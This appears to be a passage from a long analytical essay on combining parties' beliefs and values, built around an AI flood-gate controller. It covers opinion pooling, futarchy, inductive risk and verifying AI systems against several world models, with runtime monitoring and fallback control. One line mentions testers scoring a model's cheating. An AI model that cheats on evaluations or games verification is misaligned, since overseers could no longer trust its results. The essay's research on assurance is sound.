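The logarithmic pool has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It gives the same answer in either order, but it lets any party veto a state by giving it a probability of zero. It has no answer in Yang's example, since Alice and Bob between them rule out every state. Sometimes the veto is useful. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that Gilboa and colleagues' principle can bind the group to a unanimous preference that the parties would all drop if they pooled their private information. In Mongin's example with five configurations, each town gives X a probability of two-thirds, and so does every linear pool,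 although the towns' surveys together show that X is false. The logarithmic pool gets this right because it gives zero to every configuration that either town has excluded. But if a town had excluded a configuration by mistake, the logarithmic pool would exclude it too, so it is safer to ask the towns why they exclude a configuration before pooling.

### Who sets the weights

None of the theorems determines the belief weights. The parties should fix them before anyone proposes a policy, or leave them to someone who has no stake, because parties who already know the policy may agree on weights just to get it approved. In the example where a wall cuts East's loss in X to 5, a group that counts the towns equally approves the AI only if the probability of X is above two-thirds, which requires a weight of more than 7/9 on West's belief. Both towns want the AI, so East would agree to give West's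 belief a weight of 0.8, even though it thinks West is wrong about the river. The spurious agreement that separate averaging was meant to filter out would then return through the choice of weights.

That person could look at expertise or track records. Credentials alone are a weak guide, since domain experts did no better than superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. Nobody has to judge track records, because updating a linear pool moves belief weight to whoever predicted better and leaves the weights on the parties' interests unchanged. But the dam is still a problem, because track records build up fastest for the least important events.

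If the designer is unsure whom to trust, she can use a range of weights. Yang shows that a group which dislikes this kind of uncertainty, and otherwise meets his conditions, judges each policy by the least favourable weights in the range. If West's weight could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, the probability of X ranges from 0.35 to 0.65, and the AI controller is a loss for each town at one end or the other.

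Weights also affect how much a party can gain by exaggerating. If East claims to be certain of Y, an equally weighted linear pool falls from 0.5 to 0.4, while a logarithmic pool falls to zero. One of Yang's examples takes the median of the values that three experts put on a policy. An expert already below the median can't lower it by going further down, so of the three methods, the median protects best against a party that overstates its confidence. However, it also ignores how strongly an honest outlier disagrees.

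### Combining reasons instead of choices

The natural answer to the dam problem is to give each party more say on the questions it knows best. A linear pool can't do this. It uses the same weights for every event because varying them by question can conflict with unanimity. Suppose the towns should let the AI run the gates only if the gauges and the gates are both sound. West has the gauge engineers, so it decides about the gauges, and East decides about the gates. West thinks the gauges are sound and the gates are weak, and East thinks the reverse. The group concludes that both are sound and switches the AI on, although each town, on its own beliefs, would leave it off.

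In *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, Nehring (2005) studied groups that settle each reason for a decision separately and then draw the conclusion. He proved that if the procedure for each question treats yes and no alike, it is guaranteed to respect unanimity only if the same coalitions of parties win on every question, which rules out giving parties extra votes on their own speciality.

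Equal votes don't solve the problem either. Suppose a system must meet at least three of five safety criteria, and three parties vote on each criterion by majority:

| Criterion | West | East | County | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Criteria met | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

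The group can fail a system that every party thinks passes. If the system had to meet all of its criteria, requiring a supermajority on each one would prevent such conflicts. With three criteria, the group would accept that the system meets a criterion only if more than two-thirds of the parties did. But Nehring proved that when there are four or more criteria and the system must meet more than one but not all of them, every procedure of this kind except dictatorship will sometimes contradict a unanimous verdict.

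The difficulty remains when beliefs are expressed as probabilities. In Nehring's example, two investors consider a project that succeeds only if two independent events both happen, and it is worth funding if the chance of success is above 10%. One gives the events probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each puts the chance of success at 9% and would refuse. If they average their probabilities for each event and then multiply, they get 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% and invest. The logarithmic pool also gives 25%. A linear pool, which averages their probabilities for each combination of outcomes, gives 9%, but it makes the events dependent, although both investors are sure they are independent. It gives each event a probability of 0.5 but lowers the second to 0.18 if the first happens, because the first event is evidence for the beliefs of the investor who expects the second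 to fail.

Any method that pools experts' probabilities one at a time and treats the experts alike will sometimes overrule a conclusion they all share. Imagine a flood barrier with three gates, each with a main pump and a backup. The town floods if both pumps fail at any gate. Three engineers each give every pump a failure probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and treat failures as independent. In the first case, each engineer gives 0.9 to both pumps at a different gate, and all three put the chance of a flood at about 81%. In the second, each gives 0.9 to one pump at each of two gates, and all three put the chance at about 18%. In both cases, every pump gets 0.9 from one engineer and 0.1 from the other two, so a group that pools pump by pump and treats the engineers alike must reach the same flood estimate. If the threshold for evacuating is 50%, the group therefore overrules all three engineers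 in one of the cases.

Nehring thinks that unanimous preferences should sometimes be overridden. If the investors are risking their own money, he finds the case against overriding them strong, because it would mean replacing their beliefs with ones that neither holds. If they are trustees investing for a child, their preferences matter only as information. Since the events are independent, all the relevant information is in their views on each event, and it shouldn't matter that the trustee who is optimistic about one is pessimistic about the other. He accepts the paradoxical consequence that either trustee acting alone should refuse the project, while the two acting together, with no new information, should fund it.

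Nehring's argument depends on whether being right about one question makes a party more likely to be right about the others. If West's figures for the gauges, the gates and the dam all come from one model of the river, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the designer should average whole beliefs, which preserves the 9%. If the figures come from separate specialists, an error about the gauges is no evidence of an error about the dam, and she has good reason to pool question by question. A council that acts for its residents is in the trustees' position, so with separate specialists she could reasonably reach a conclusion that neither town holds.

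## Have institutions managed to separate questions of fact from questions of value?

Combining beliefs and values separately requires sorting the questions into two kinds and deciding who answers each. Governments have tried this for about fifty years, usually by giving questions of fact to experts and questions of value to voters or officials. This has helped, but the experts' work often involves judging which mistakes would be worse, which is a question of value.

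### Choosing a bullet in Denver

In 1974 the Denver police department decided to replace its round-nosed handgun bullets, which it thought did too little to stop people from shooting back. Its chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, claiming that it would flatten on impact, penetrate less deeply, stop people more effectively and ricochet less. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups, said it was an outlawed "dum-dum" bullet that caused worse injuries. The Denver Public Library holds a proposed *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* from that year.

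*Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes an argument over police use of hollow-point bullets. Both sides debated particular bullets and looked for ballistics experts to support them, which hid the reasons for their preferences. Someone who opposed the hollow-point might have thought it more likely to kill, or might have agreed with the police about its effects but cared more about the people they shot. Kenneth Hammond, a psychologist at the University of Colorado, and his colleague Leonard Adelman thought the policymakers were judging ballistics without being qualified to, and the ballistics experts were making policy badly.

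Hammond and Adelman's study, which *Science* published in 1976, used policymakers' concerns to choose three criteria for rating police bullets: how well a bullet stops an attacker, how likely it is to cause serious injury, and how likely it is to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each criterion. Hammond and Adelman combined the ratings with equal weights and found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the existing one and was less likely to injure them seriously or threaten bystanders. The police department and the city council accepted it, and the police put it into use.

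The public hearings had not produced such a bullet, so the method clearly helped. But because the new bullet was better than the old one on all three counts, the police and their critics could both prefer it without agreeing on any weights. The weights mattered only for choosing between the new candidates, as these invented ratings show (higher is better):

| | Stopping an attacker | Avoiding serious injury | Protecting bystanders | Equal weights | Stopping counts for 80% |
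|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old bullet | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Bullet A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Bullet B | 90 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 78 |

Equal weights are not neutral either. Dhami and Mumpower report that the experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights on three scales gave about two-thirds of the total to nearly a single concern. If the table counted those two scales as one, with half the total weight, bullet B would tie with bullet A. Dhami and Mumpower don't say who chose the equal weights, although in Adelman's own summary of the method, policymakers are responsible for every value judgement.

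The choice of dimensions also limits which facts anyone examines. When a midwestern police department considered hollow-point bullets, people also disagreed about how the change would affect officers' morale and relations with the public. Those are questions of fact that a ballistics expert can't answer.

Writing the weights down also lets a calculation apply them the same way each time, which removes disputes caused by inconsistent judgment. In experiments inspired by Hammond's approach, the psychologist Berndt Brehmer found that pairs of people who began with different ways of judging the evidence gradually adopted similar ones, but kept disagreeing because they applied them inconsistently. A consistent calculation can't help the towns on the river, whose interests really conflict.

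### Assessing risks and managing them

Denver's procedure was for a single decision, but the US government tried to make the division routine for toxic chemicals. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) distinguished *risk assessment*, which estimates how much harm a substance does, from *risk management*, which decides what to do about it. Assessors establish whether the substance can cause a disease, how the risk varies with the dose and how much of it people are exposed to, and combine these into an overall description of the risk. Managers weigh that description against costs and other concerns.

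The Council did not claim that assessment was free of policy. Assessors run out of data at many points and have to make assumptions. Suppose 10% of rats that receive 100 units of a chemical each day develop tumours, people receive 0.1 units, and the law allows a risk of one in a million:

| Assumption about low doses | Estimated risk to people | Legal? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is proportional to the dose | 1 in 10,000 | No, 100 times too high |
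| Risk is proportional to the square of the dose | 1 in 10 million | Yes |
| There is no risk below 1 unit | None | Yes |

An experiment could hardly settle this, because even under the first assumption only one rat in 10,000 would develop a tumour at the human dose. The Council recommended that agencies write guidelines specifying which assumption to use when the science leaves the question open. For chemicals that cause cancer, US agencies generally assumed that risk is proportional to dose, an assumption that overestimates the danger if it is wrong. Choosing it is a value judgement, but the agency makes that judgement once, in public, before it knows whose product will fail.

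Later Council reports kept the distinction but changed the order of work. *Understanding Risk* (1996) recommended that analysis and discussion with the people affected inform each other throughout, since an assessment can be scientifically sound and still address the wrong question. *Science and Decisions* (2009) advised assessors to start with the options under consideration, and to let managers and affected groups help frame the questions but not dictate the findings.

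The river example supports this change, because an assessor can't know which facts are worth finding without knowing what the parties care about. An assessor working alone might spend years estimating the probability of state X, even though a designer who counts the towns equally would reject the AI whatever the estimate. With the wall on the east bank, she would only need to know whether the probability was above two-thirds.

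### Voting on goals and betting on results

Robin Hanson, the economist who defended common priors, wants to replace the experts with a market. He proposed this system, called *futarchy*, in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013). Voters elect representatives who define national welfare and oversee its measurement afterwards, speculators bet on which policies will raise it, and the government adopts a policy when market prices indicate that it will raise the measure. Hanson told the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy combines values and information, and that he would change only how it handles information, which he thinks it does badly.

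Suppose the towns vote to score each year from 0 to 100, based on flood damage and harvests. One contract pays $1 for each point of next year's score if the AI runs the gates, and buyers get their money back if it doesn't. Another contract pays the same if the gates stay under manual control. If the prices are $64 and $59, the towns switch the AI on. A trader who expects a score of only 55 under the AI can sell the first contract at $64 and expect to make $9, so traders who know something about the river have a reason to reveal it through the price.

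If the score were the sum of the towns' utilities, futarchy would reject the controller that both towns want, just as averaging their beliefs and values separately does.

The towns would still have to agree on what the score measures. A resident who already wants the AI can vote for whichever measure is likely to favour it, so her beliefs affect the vote on values. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that values and beliefs can be separated as easily as Hanson's slogan implies. Anything the measure leaves out, such as the distress of living with floods, would also have no effect on the decision.

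### When a price reflects something else

A more technical objection is that the contracts estimate the score *if* the towns adopt the AI, which may differ from what the AI would *cause*. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. Under manual control the score is 80 in a good year and 40 in a bad one, and the AI always lowers it by 5. The council can tell which kind of year is coming, but the traders can't. The council has more money to spend in good years, so it adopts the AI in 80% of them and in only 20% of bad ones.

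| | Price if the AI is adopted | Price under manual control |
|---|---|---|
| Council decides | 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 35 = 67 | 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48 |
| Coin toss decides | 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 35 = 55 | 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 |

The traders price the contracts correctly, but the AI looks 19 points better when it is actually 5 points worse. This happens because adoption is more likely in a good year, so the price includes the good year's effect.

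Defenders of futarchy can reply that the council shouldn't have this discretion. If the price decides adoption as soon as trading closes, and the council has already published what it knows or traded on it, then adoption tells traders nothing more about the year. This is a good reply when the rule is binding. But the problem returns if the council can delay or veto the AI after seeing the price, and few governments would give up that power over flood gates.

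Another fix is to let a lottery make some of the decisions, but a small lottery does little by itself. If a coin toss decides in one year out of ten and the council decides in the rest, the prices are about 66 and 49, almost as misleading as before. To get prices of 55 and 60, the towns would have to refund all bets except those in lottery years. Traders would then have a tenth of the incentive to study the river, and the towns would have to accept a coin toss about once every ten years. That might be tolerable for a scheme that hands out small grants.

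Hanson has noted that most of the practical interest has come from organisations that run on blockchains. MetaDAO has accepted or rejected proposals since 2023 by comparing conditional prices of its own token. In 2025 the blockchain project Optimism let a play-money market choose some grant recipients while a committee chose others. The traders forecast far more growth than followed, but because they used play money, this is weak evidence about real markets. Neither trial is a good test of separating facts from values, because people who hold the same token mostly want the same thing and so have little to vote on.

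### How much evidence is enough?

Hammond's experts, the risk assessors and Hanson's traders are all supposed to settle the facts without making value judgements. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't do this. He granted that critics had plausible answers to the usual arguments for this view, such as that scientists choose which problems to study or can't escape their prejudices. His own argument was that no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want much better evidence that a medicine contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

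Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. MacCoun (1998), in a review of research on biased interpretations of evidence, gives a formula for the standard of proof that minimises the expected cost of error. Suppose the hypothesis is that the flood controller is unsafe. Accept it if its probability is higher than

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

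Suppose two engineers both think the probability that the controller is unsafe is 0.2. One considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a false alarm, so her threshold is 0.1 and she reports that the controller is unsafe. The other considers it a little over twice as bad, so his threshold is 0.3 and he reports that the case is unproven. They agree about the facts and the evidence, but a council that hears only their verdicts will think they disagree about the controller.

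Engineers can also give the same verdict while disagreeing about both the facts and how bad different mistakes would be. If one has a probability of 0.15 and a threshold of 0.1, and the other has a probability of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5, both say "unsafe". Verdicts can therefore produce a kind of spurious unanimity even among experts who have no stake in the river.

### Reporting probabilities instead of verdicts

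In the standard reply to Rudner, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can state how probable each one is and let others decide what to do. Both engineers would then say 0.2, and each town would apply its own threshold. MacCoun's analysis supports this division. He calls the standard of proof a policy decision, and says that differences in how people value errors can justify different verdicts, but not different readings of how strongly the same evidence supports a hypothesis. If two engineers report different probabilities after seeing the same data, they must have a reason other than how they value errors.

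Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who says the probability is 0.2 is accepting a claim, and must have decided that the evidence was good enough to support that number. She can report a range instead, but how wide to make it depends on how bad it would be if the truth fell outside it. Rudner's objection is correct, but it matters more for some estimates than others. A hydrologist who forecasts floods every week soon finds out whether her 20% forecasts come true a fifth of the time. Someone who estimates the chance of an unprecedented disaster can't check the estimate this way, so a choice made out of caution can remain in it permanently.

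The philosopher Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that value judgments can enter scientific work before anyone calculates a probability. Her main case was research on dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists counted the tumours on slides of rats' livers, and later reviewers of the same slides got different counts. Someone has to decide how to classify a borderline slide. Calling it a tumour risks overstating the danger, and calling it harmless risks understating it. If 10 of 50 rats have clear tumours and 8 more are borderline, the rate is 20% or 36%, depending on how the borderline cases are classified.

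Experts could publish both figures. But ten such choices, each with two reasonable options, would produce 1,024 versions of the result, more than any council could consider. A more practical rule is to disclose the few choices that would change the decision. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, a reader mainly needed to know how the testers had scored cheating.

Experts may not know what standard they are applying. According to MacCoun, how much mock jurors said they disliked each kind of error predicted their verdicts better than the standards of proof they said they were using. He also describes an experiment in which scientists were more willing to publish a study, and rated the same methods more favourably, if its topic was important. Their willingness to publish is defensible, since important findings may be worth some extra risk of error, but their higher rating of the methods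 is much harder to defend. Asking for a probability would not remove that bias.

Separating fact from value is still useful. Douglas notes that by about 1980 "value-free" science had come to mean science free of ethical and political values, with exceptions for matters such as the choice of projects. She proposes instead that values may help a scientist decide how much evidence to require, but may not take the place of evidence. For example, a scientist may demand more proof that a chemical is safe if a mistake could kill people, but may not conclude that it is dangerous because she dislikes the manufacturer.

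Some writers on policy had already settled for less than a complete separation. *When Values Conflict* claims only that analysis can provide "at least a partial separation" of arguments over means from disputes about ends. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, thinks it is enough to remove the blatant value statements. He suggests that some factual disputes look hopeless because one side benefits from stating its claims in a form that is hard to test. Someone who claims that apple juice is harmful at five gallons a year can always claim a subtler harm instead, because it is hard to prove that an effect doesn't exist. Mazur's modest standard seems right for most negotiations, and a simple way to apply it is to ask each party what result would show that it was wrong.

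### Expert reports on AI

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is the most prominent attempt to separate questions of fact from questions of value about AI. It is the second edition of an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with more than 100 expert contributors and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and several international organisations. It aims to give policymakers a shared scientific understanding of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them, but it does not recommend specific policies. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in 2025, has a similar mandate to inform policy without prescribing it.

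The report comes close to describing inductive risk when it says that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed to harm. It rightly leaves policymakers to judge which mistake would be worse.

Values still affect what the report covers. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and gives less attention to topics such as privacy and copyright than the first edition did. That is a reasonable use of limited space, but people who care most about those topics would have chosen differently. The choice of topics resembles the choice of dimensions in Denver, except that there the dimensions came from policymakers' concerns. Governments could play that role here by choosing the questions and leaving the answers to the experts.

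A panel that seeks consensus may not be the right kind of body. According to MacCoun, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker recommended neutral investigation when people only want to know the truth and an adversarial process, like a trial, when their interests conflict. MacCoun objects that research on social questions usually involves both truth-seeking and conflicting interests. Questions about AI do too, since a developer's forecast affects its profits. In the late 1960s the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz began promoting a compromise, the "science court", in which a jury of accomplished scientists would hear testimony on a disputed question of fact and report its conclusions to policymakers.

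MacCoun also reports that group discussion often amplifies a bias that members share, whereas opposing biases can correct each other. A panel's membership therefore matters as much as its promise not to make recommendations. Bengio has argued for stronger precautions, and a group made up only of people who agreed with him might set its standards of proof accordingly without noticing. The wide range of governments that nominate members provides some protection. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that discussion doesn't always bring experts' views closer together, and a consensus text can hide their disagreement behind vague wording. A report that gave the spread of its contributors' probabilities would be more useful to parties who have to negotiate.

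The report also has to rely on other people's verdicts. It describes how several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That standard already puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. This may be sensible, but readers can't tell whether a company thought the chance of such help was 1% or 40%, or what test result would have led it to release the model without the safeguards. A fact-finding body could ask companies for both, and report which testing choices would have changed the answer, without recommending any policy.

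## Should an AI be verified against one shared world model or one for each party?

Even a good fact-finding panel may leave the parties with different probabilities. An engineer certifying an AI system must then choose whose probabilities to use, and that choice can determine whether the system passes. For example, the flood controller met a 0.25 limit on flooding the west bank under West's beliefs but exceeded it under East's.

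### What a guarantee consists of

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems to come with the kind of assurance that regulators already demand for aircraft and nuclear plants. They argue that testing alone can't provide it, because testers may miss a serious failure and real use may differ from the test. They compare the problem to bridge building, where about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and failures fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

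Their formal definition of a guarantee has three components. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI observes. The safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a flood, to each pair of a policy and a world model. The verifier computes or bounds that number.

The system passes if the number falls within a permitted range. The number depends on both the policy and the world model, so a limit such as "at most 1% risk" is meaningful only if the world model is specified.

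The world model returns a set of distributions because some uncertainty is *Knightian*, meaning that nobody can put a probability on it. Human behaviour is the main example. A designer who can't predict what a gate operator will do can list several possible behaviours and require the verifier to check them all. Dalrymple and colleagues also let the guarantee rest on one world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them. They present these options mainly as ways to handle uncertainty about the world, but parties who disagree about the world can use them too.

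The paper ranks world models by quality. The ranking starts at level 0, where there is no model, and moves through black-box simulators learned from data to models that human experts have fully audited (level 3) and models proved consistent with the laws of physics (level 4). At level 5 the specification must hold in every possible world, so no model is needed. Two parties could each bring a level 3 model and still disagree, because experts can check that a model is clear and reasonable without establishing that its probabilities are right.

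### One limit and two models

Suppose the parties agree that an AI system may fail with a probability of at most 1%. Some of them hold world model M1 and the others hold M2. The designer has three candidate policies:

| Policy | Failure under M1 | Failure under M2 | Failure under a mixture (80% M1, 20% M2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 4% | 0.96% |
| B | 3% | 0.3% | 2.46% |
| C | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.82% |

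She could verify them in four ways:

- **Agreed model:** the parties settle on one model and she ignores the other. A and C pass under M1, and B and C pass under M2.
- **Weighted mixture:** she gives each model a probability and checks the average. With the weights in the table, A and C pass.
- **Every model:** a policy must meet the limit under M1 and also under M2. Only C passes.
- **Own model:** each party sets a limit on the harm it cares about, and she checks that limit only in that party's model.

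Verifying against one shared model takes the least work, and it works well when the parties agree about the facts, as engineers who run the same power grid might. If they disagree but adopt one model anyway, the side that gave way receives a certificate it has no reason to believe. For example, those who hold M2 would be told that policy A fails 0.2% of the time but believe the true rate is twenty times higher.

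There are good arguments for pooling beliefs in a mixture, which looks like a fair compromise, but the average can hide large differences between the models. Policy A's 0.96% is a weighted average of 0.2% and 4%, and a certificate that reports only the average would look the same for a policy that fails 0.96% of the time in both models. The verdict also depends heavily on the weights. A passes only if M1 has a weight of at least 79%, and B passes only if M1 has a weight of at most 26%, so the party that sets the weights can often choose the policy.

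Researchers in formal verification have studied both the mixture and the every-model guarantee for other purposes. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin, 2014) introduces a model of a controller that can see the state of the world but doesn't know which of several sets of probabilities governs it. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) shows how the two kinds of guarantee are related.

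One of their results bounds a policy's failure rate under the worst model. If the policy's average failure rate is 0.96% and M2 has a weight of 0.2, its failure rate under M2 is at most 0.96 ÷ 0.2 = 4.8%. To use a mixture to guarantee at most 1% under M2, a designer would therefore need an average of 0.2% or less. That is much too strict, since it would reject C, which is safe in both models but averages 0.82%. With ten models of equal weight, the average would have to be 0.1% or less.

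Bordais and Raskin also show that a mixture and an every-model guarantee are equivalent when the allowed probability of failure is zero. If a policy has no chance of failing under a mixture that gives every model some weight, it has no chance of failing in any of the models. The choice between the two therefore matters only when the parties tolerate some risk, as they must in most real projects.

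A designer who can't find a policy that passes can use a third result to check whether one exists. For each possible weighting of the models, she finds the highest achievable average success rate. The lowest of these averages is the best success rate she can guarantee in every model. Without policy C, for example, weights of 57% on M1 and 43% on M2 give A and B the same average failure rate of 1.84%, so choosing between them at random can't do better. This one weighting proves that neither A, B, nor any random choice between them can meet the 1% limit in both models.

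The designer can still achieve the 1.84% failure rate under either model by choosing at random, picking A with a probability of 42% and B otherwise. The worst case is 4% for A alone and 3% for B alone. Chatterjee, Doven and colleagues (2025) note in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* that such randomised policies are needed in general when near-certain success is impossible. Parties may find this hard to accept, because once the designer has made the draw, one side will believe that the chosen policy breaks the limit.

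### A spurious certificate

Checking each party's limit in that party's own model is appealing because it lets every party judge its own risk. This also happens by default if each party hires its own auditor and the developer collects the certificates.

Suppose each town will accept the flood controller only if the probability that its own bank floods is at most 25%. The controller would flood the west bank only in state Y, to which West gives a probability of 0.2, so West's auditor finds a 20% risk and signs. East's auditor finds the same risk to the east bank and also signs. Both auditors have done their calculations correctly. Here is what they would have found if they had also checked the other town's limit:

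| Limit | In West's model | In East's model |
|---|---|---|
| West bank floods with probability at most 25% | 20%, passes | 80%, fails |
| East bank floods with probability at most 25% | 80%, fails | 20%, passes |

The controller always floods one bank in high water, so the two risks add up to 100% in any model. Both towns can have a 20% certificate only because the certificates come from different models. This is spurious unanimity again, but it is harder to notice because each town now has a mathematical proof to rely on.

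Checking every limit in every model exposes the problem at once. Any single model would also expose it, whether the parties agreed on it or the designer made it by mixing theirs, because West's limit holds only if the probability of X is at least 0.75, and East's only if it is at most 0.25.

Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proof certificates will help parties cooperate when they don't trust each other, much as inspections helped countries to ratify nuclear treaties. The comparison is fair when the parties are asking the same question. An inspector who counts warheads gives both sides the same count, but the towns' auditors would each give a number that the other town rejects, even if both towns fully trusted the proofs.

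West could reasonably object to the cross-check, because the west bank belongs to West and the town may not see why East's opinion of the river should stop it from taking a risk there. A designer could respect this by letting a party waive a failure that concerns only its own limit and appears only in another party's model. But in the flood gates case both towns would sign waivers, and verification would again produce the spurious certificate.

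A better rule would allow waivers only if at least one model satisfies every limit, which adapts the no-betting test to certificates. If the controller could flood only the west bank, both towns' limits would hold in West's model, and West could go ahead despite East's warnings. With the original controller, no model satisfies both limits, so the rule would not allow waivers.

### The cost of checking everything

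If ten parties each have one limit and one model, checking every limit against every model takes 100 proofs, while checking each limit only against its own party's model takes ten. The 100 proofs are less of a burden than they sound, because they are separate and a computer can reuse a model. Dalrymple and colleagues expect most of the work of verification to be done once, when people write the specifications and develop the methods, so that each new AI system takes much less work to verify. A party's model of a river, for example, could be used to check every system proposed for that river. But they acknowledge that proving even fairly simple properties of software currently takes a lot of specialised work, and they are counting on AI to do most of it.

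Finding a policy that passes in every model is harder than checking one. Chatterjee and colleagues studied whether a controller can get arbitrarily close to certain success in every model. If the number of models is fixed, a computer can answer this in *polynomial time*, meaning the time grows only as a power of the problem's size. If the number of models can grow too, the problem is *PSPACE-complete*, and every known method can take exponentially long. If some failure is allowed, Bordais and Raskin's method can approximate the best possible guarantee, but it may need an exponentially large amount of memory.

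These results assume that the AI can observe the state of the world. If its observations are imperfect and it runs indefinitely, no algorithm can solve the corresponding problems in every case, which is a good reason to certify a system for a limited period. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest doing this, partly because it makes verification easier. The system would shut down or move to a safe mode if nobody renewed the certificate.

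The more serious drawback is excessive caution, because adding a model can rule policies out but can never let one in. Suppose a third group adds a model, M3, under which C fails 1.5% of the time. No policy now passes, so the gates stay under manual control. If manual control fails 2% of the time under M3, then by its own model the third group has blocked the safer system.

One remedy is to compare the AI with what would happen without it. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme, gives an example of a specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. C would meet such a limit under M3. An AI that failed 9% of the time would also meet it if manual control failed 10% of the time, so the parties may want the relative limit only as an exception where the existing arrangement already breaks the absolute limit.

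Carelessly combining the parties' world models can add caution that no party asked for. Suppose a disaster needs a surge upstream followed by a jammed gate. One party gives the surge a probability of 10% and the jam 1%, and the other gives the surge 1% and the jam 10%, so both put the chance of disaster at 0.1%. If the designer builds one world model that contains both parties' figures for each event, a verifier that assumes the worst at every step will multiply 10% by 10% and get 1%. The designer should instead keep each party's model whole and check the models one at a time, as Raskin's approach does.

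### Who may submit a model?

An every-model guarantee gives a veto to anyone who can add a model to the list. A rival developer could submit one in which the system nearly always fails. The other designs can be manipulated to pass a system instead of blocking it. In own-model checks, a developer can meet its own limit by submitting an optimistic model. In a mixture that weights all models equally, it can submit the same model several times. With one copy each of M1 and M2, policy A fails 2.1% of the time and doesn't pass. If M1's supporters submit four slightly different versions of it, the weights become 80 to 20 and A passes at 0.96%. The designer can prevent this by weighting parties instead of models, although a company could still gain weight by setting up subsidiaries. Duplicate models have no effect on an every-model guarantee.

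An entry test would keep out some bad models. The parties could keep a shared record of past observations and reject any model that fit it far worse than the best one submitted. But a careful saboteur could pass this test by copying M1 and changing only the chance that the dam fails, to 5% a year. Fifty years without a failure would have a probability of about 8% in that model, which is far too high to justify rejecting it. For rare disasters, the entry test therefore has to rely on reasons as well as data. The parties could require the submitter to explain where the 5% came from and what finding would change it, and have independent experts audit the answer.

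Some parties will have honest models that they want to keep private because the models contain trade secrets or reveal security weaknesses. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* suggests that stakeholders could share information privately with the AI system and not with each other. A verifier could likewise keep each party's model private and announce only which policies had failed. But then nobody else could audit a model used to veto their project. A policy's failure under a secret model might be a good reason to delay and investigate, but it is hard to see why it should be enough for a veto.

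### When the parties describe the world differently

Under Critch's theorem, West can describe the riverbed with two states and East with nine. For guarantees that hold in every model, Chatterjee and colleagues make the stricter assumption that all the models have the same states and differ only in their probabilities.

In theory, a designer can avoid this problem. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) reports a proof that three kinds of problem are equivalent when the AI can't see everything: those where the models differ in how the world changes, those where they differ in what counts as success, and those where they differ only in where the world starts. A designer can therefore put West's two states and East's nine into one list of eleven. The world starts in either West's part of the list or East's and stays there, so neither town has to adopt the other's description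 of the riverbed.

However, they do need a shared description of harm. To check West's limit in East's model, the verifier must know which of East's states count as a flood on the west bank. That may be simple for floods, but suppose East also sets a limit on groundwater pollution, and West's model doesn't include groundwater. The designer could treat pollution in West's model as something that might or might not happen, and have the verifier assume the worst. Every policy would then fail East's limit in West's model, just because West had never considered groundwater. It would be better to ask West to extend its model, or to let West use East's account of groundwater until it has its own.

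Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a coarser description of the world can make it easier to state a specification and prove that a policy meets it, but may make the predictions less accurate. The coarse model needs to be a *sound abstraction* of the detailed one, which roughly means that it allows for everything that could happen under the detailed model. If two parties' models are both sound abstractions of the same detailed model, the parties don't really disagree, and the designer can verify against whichever model is more convenient.

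The parties may also mean different things by "harm." Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting definition in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better one. West might take a dry field as the default, while a developer might prefer the field's average condition over the past twenty years, which included several floods. They could agree on every probability and on a 1% limit for harm, and still disagree about whether the AI had passed.

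### Dropping a model that the data refute

A long list of world models can get shorter after the AI is deployed. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring an AI while it runs for signs that its world model is inaccurate, and handing control to a trustworthy backup system if they appear. (Simply switching off a flood controller, like switching off a moving car, is not always safe.) With several models, the monitor can drop the ones that fit the observations badly and leave the AI running on the rest.

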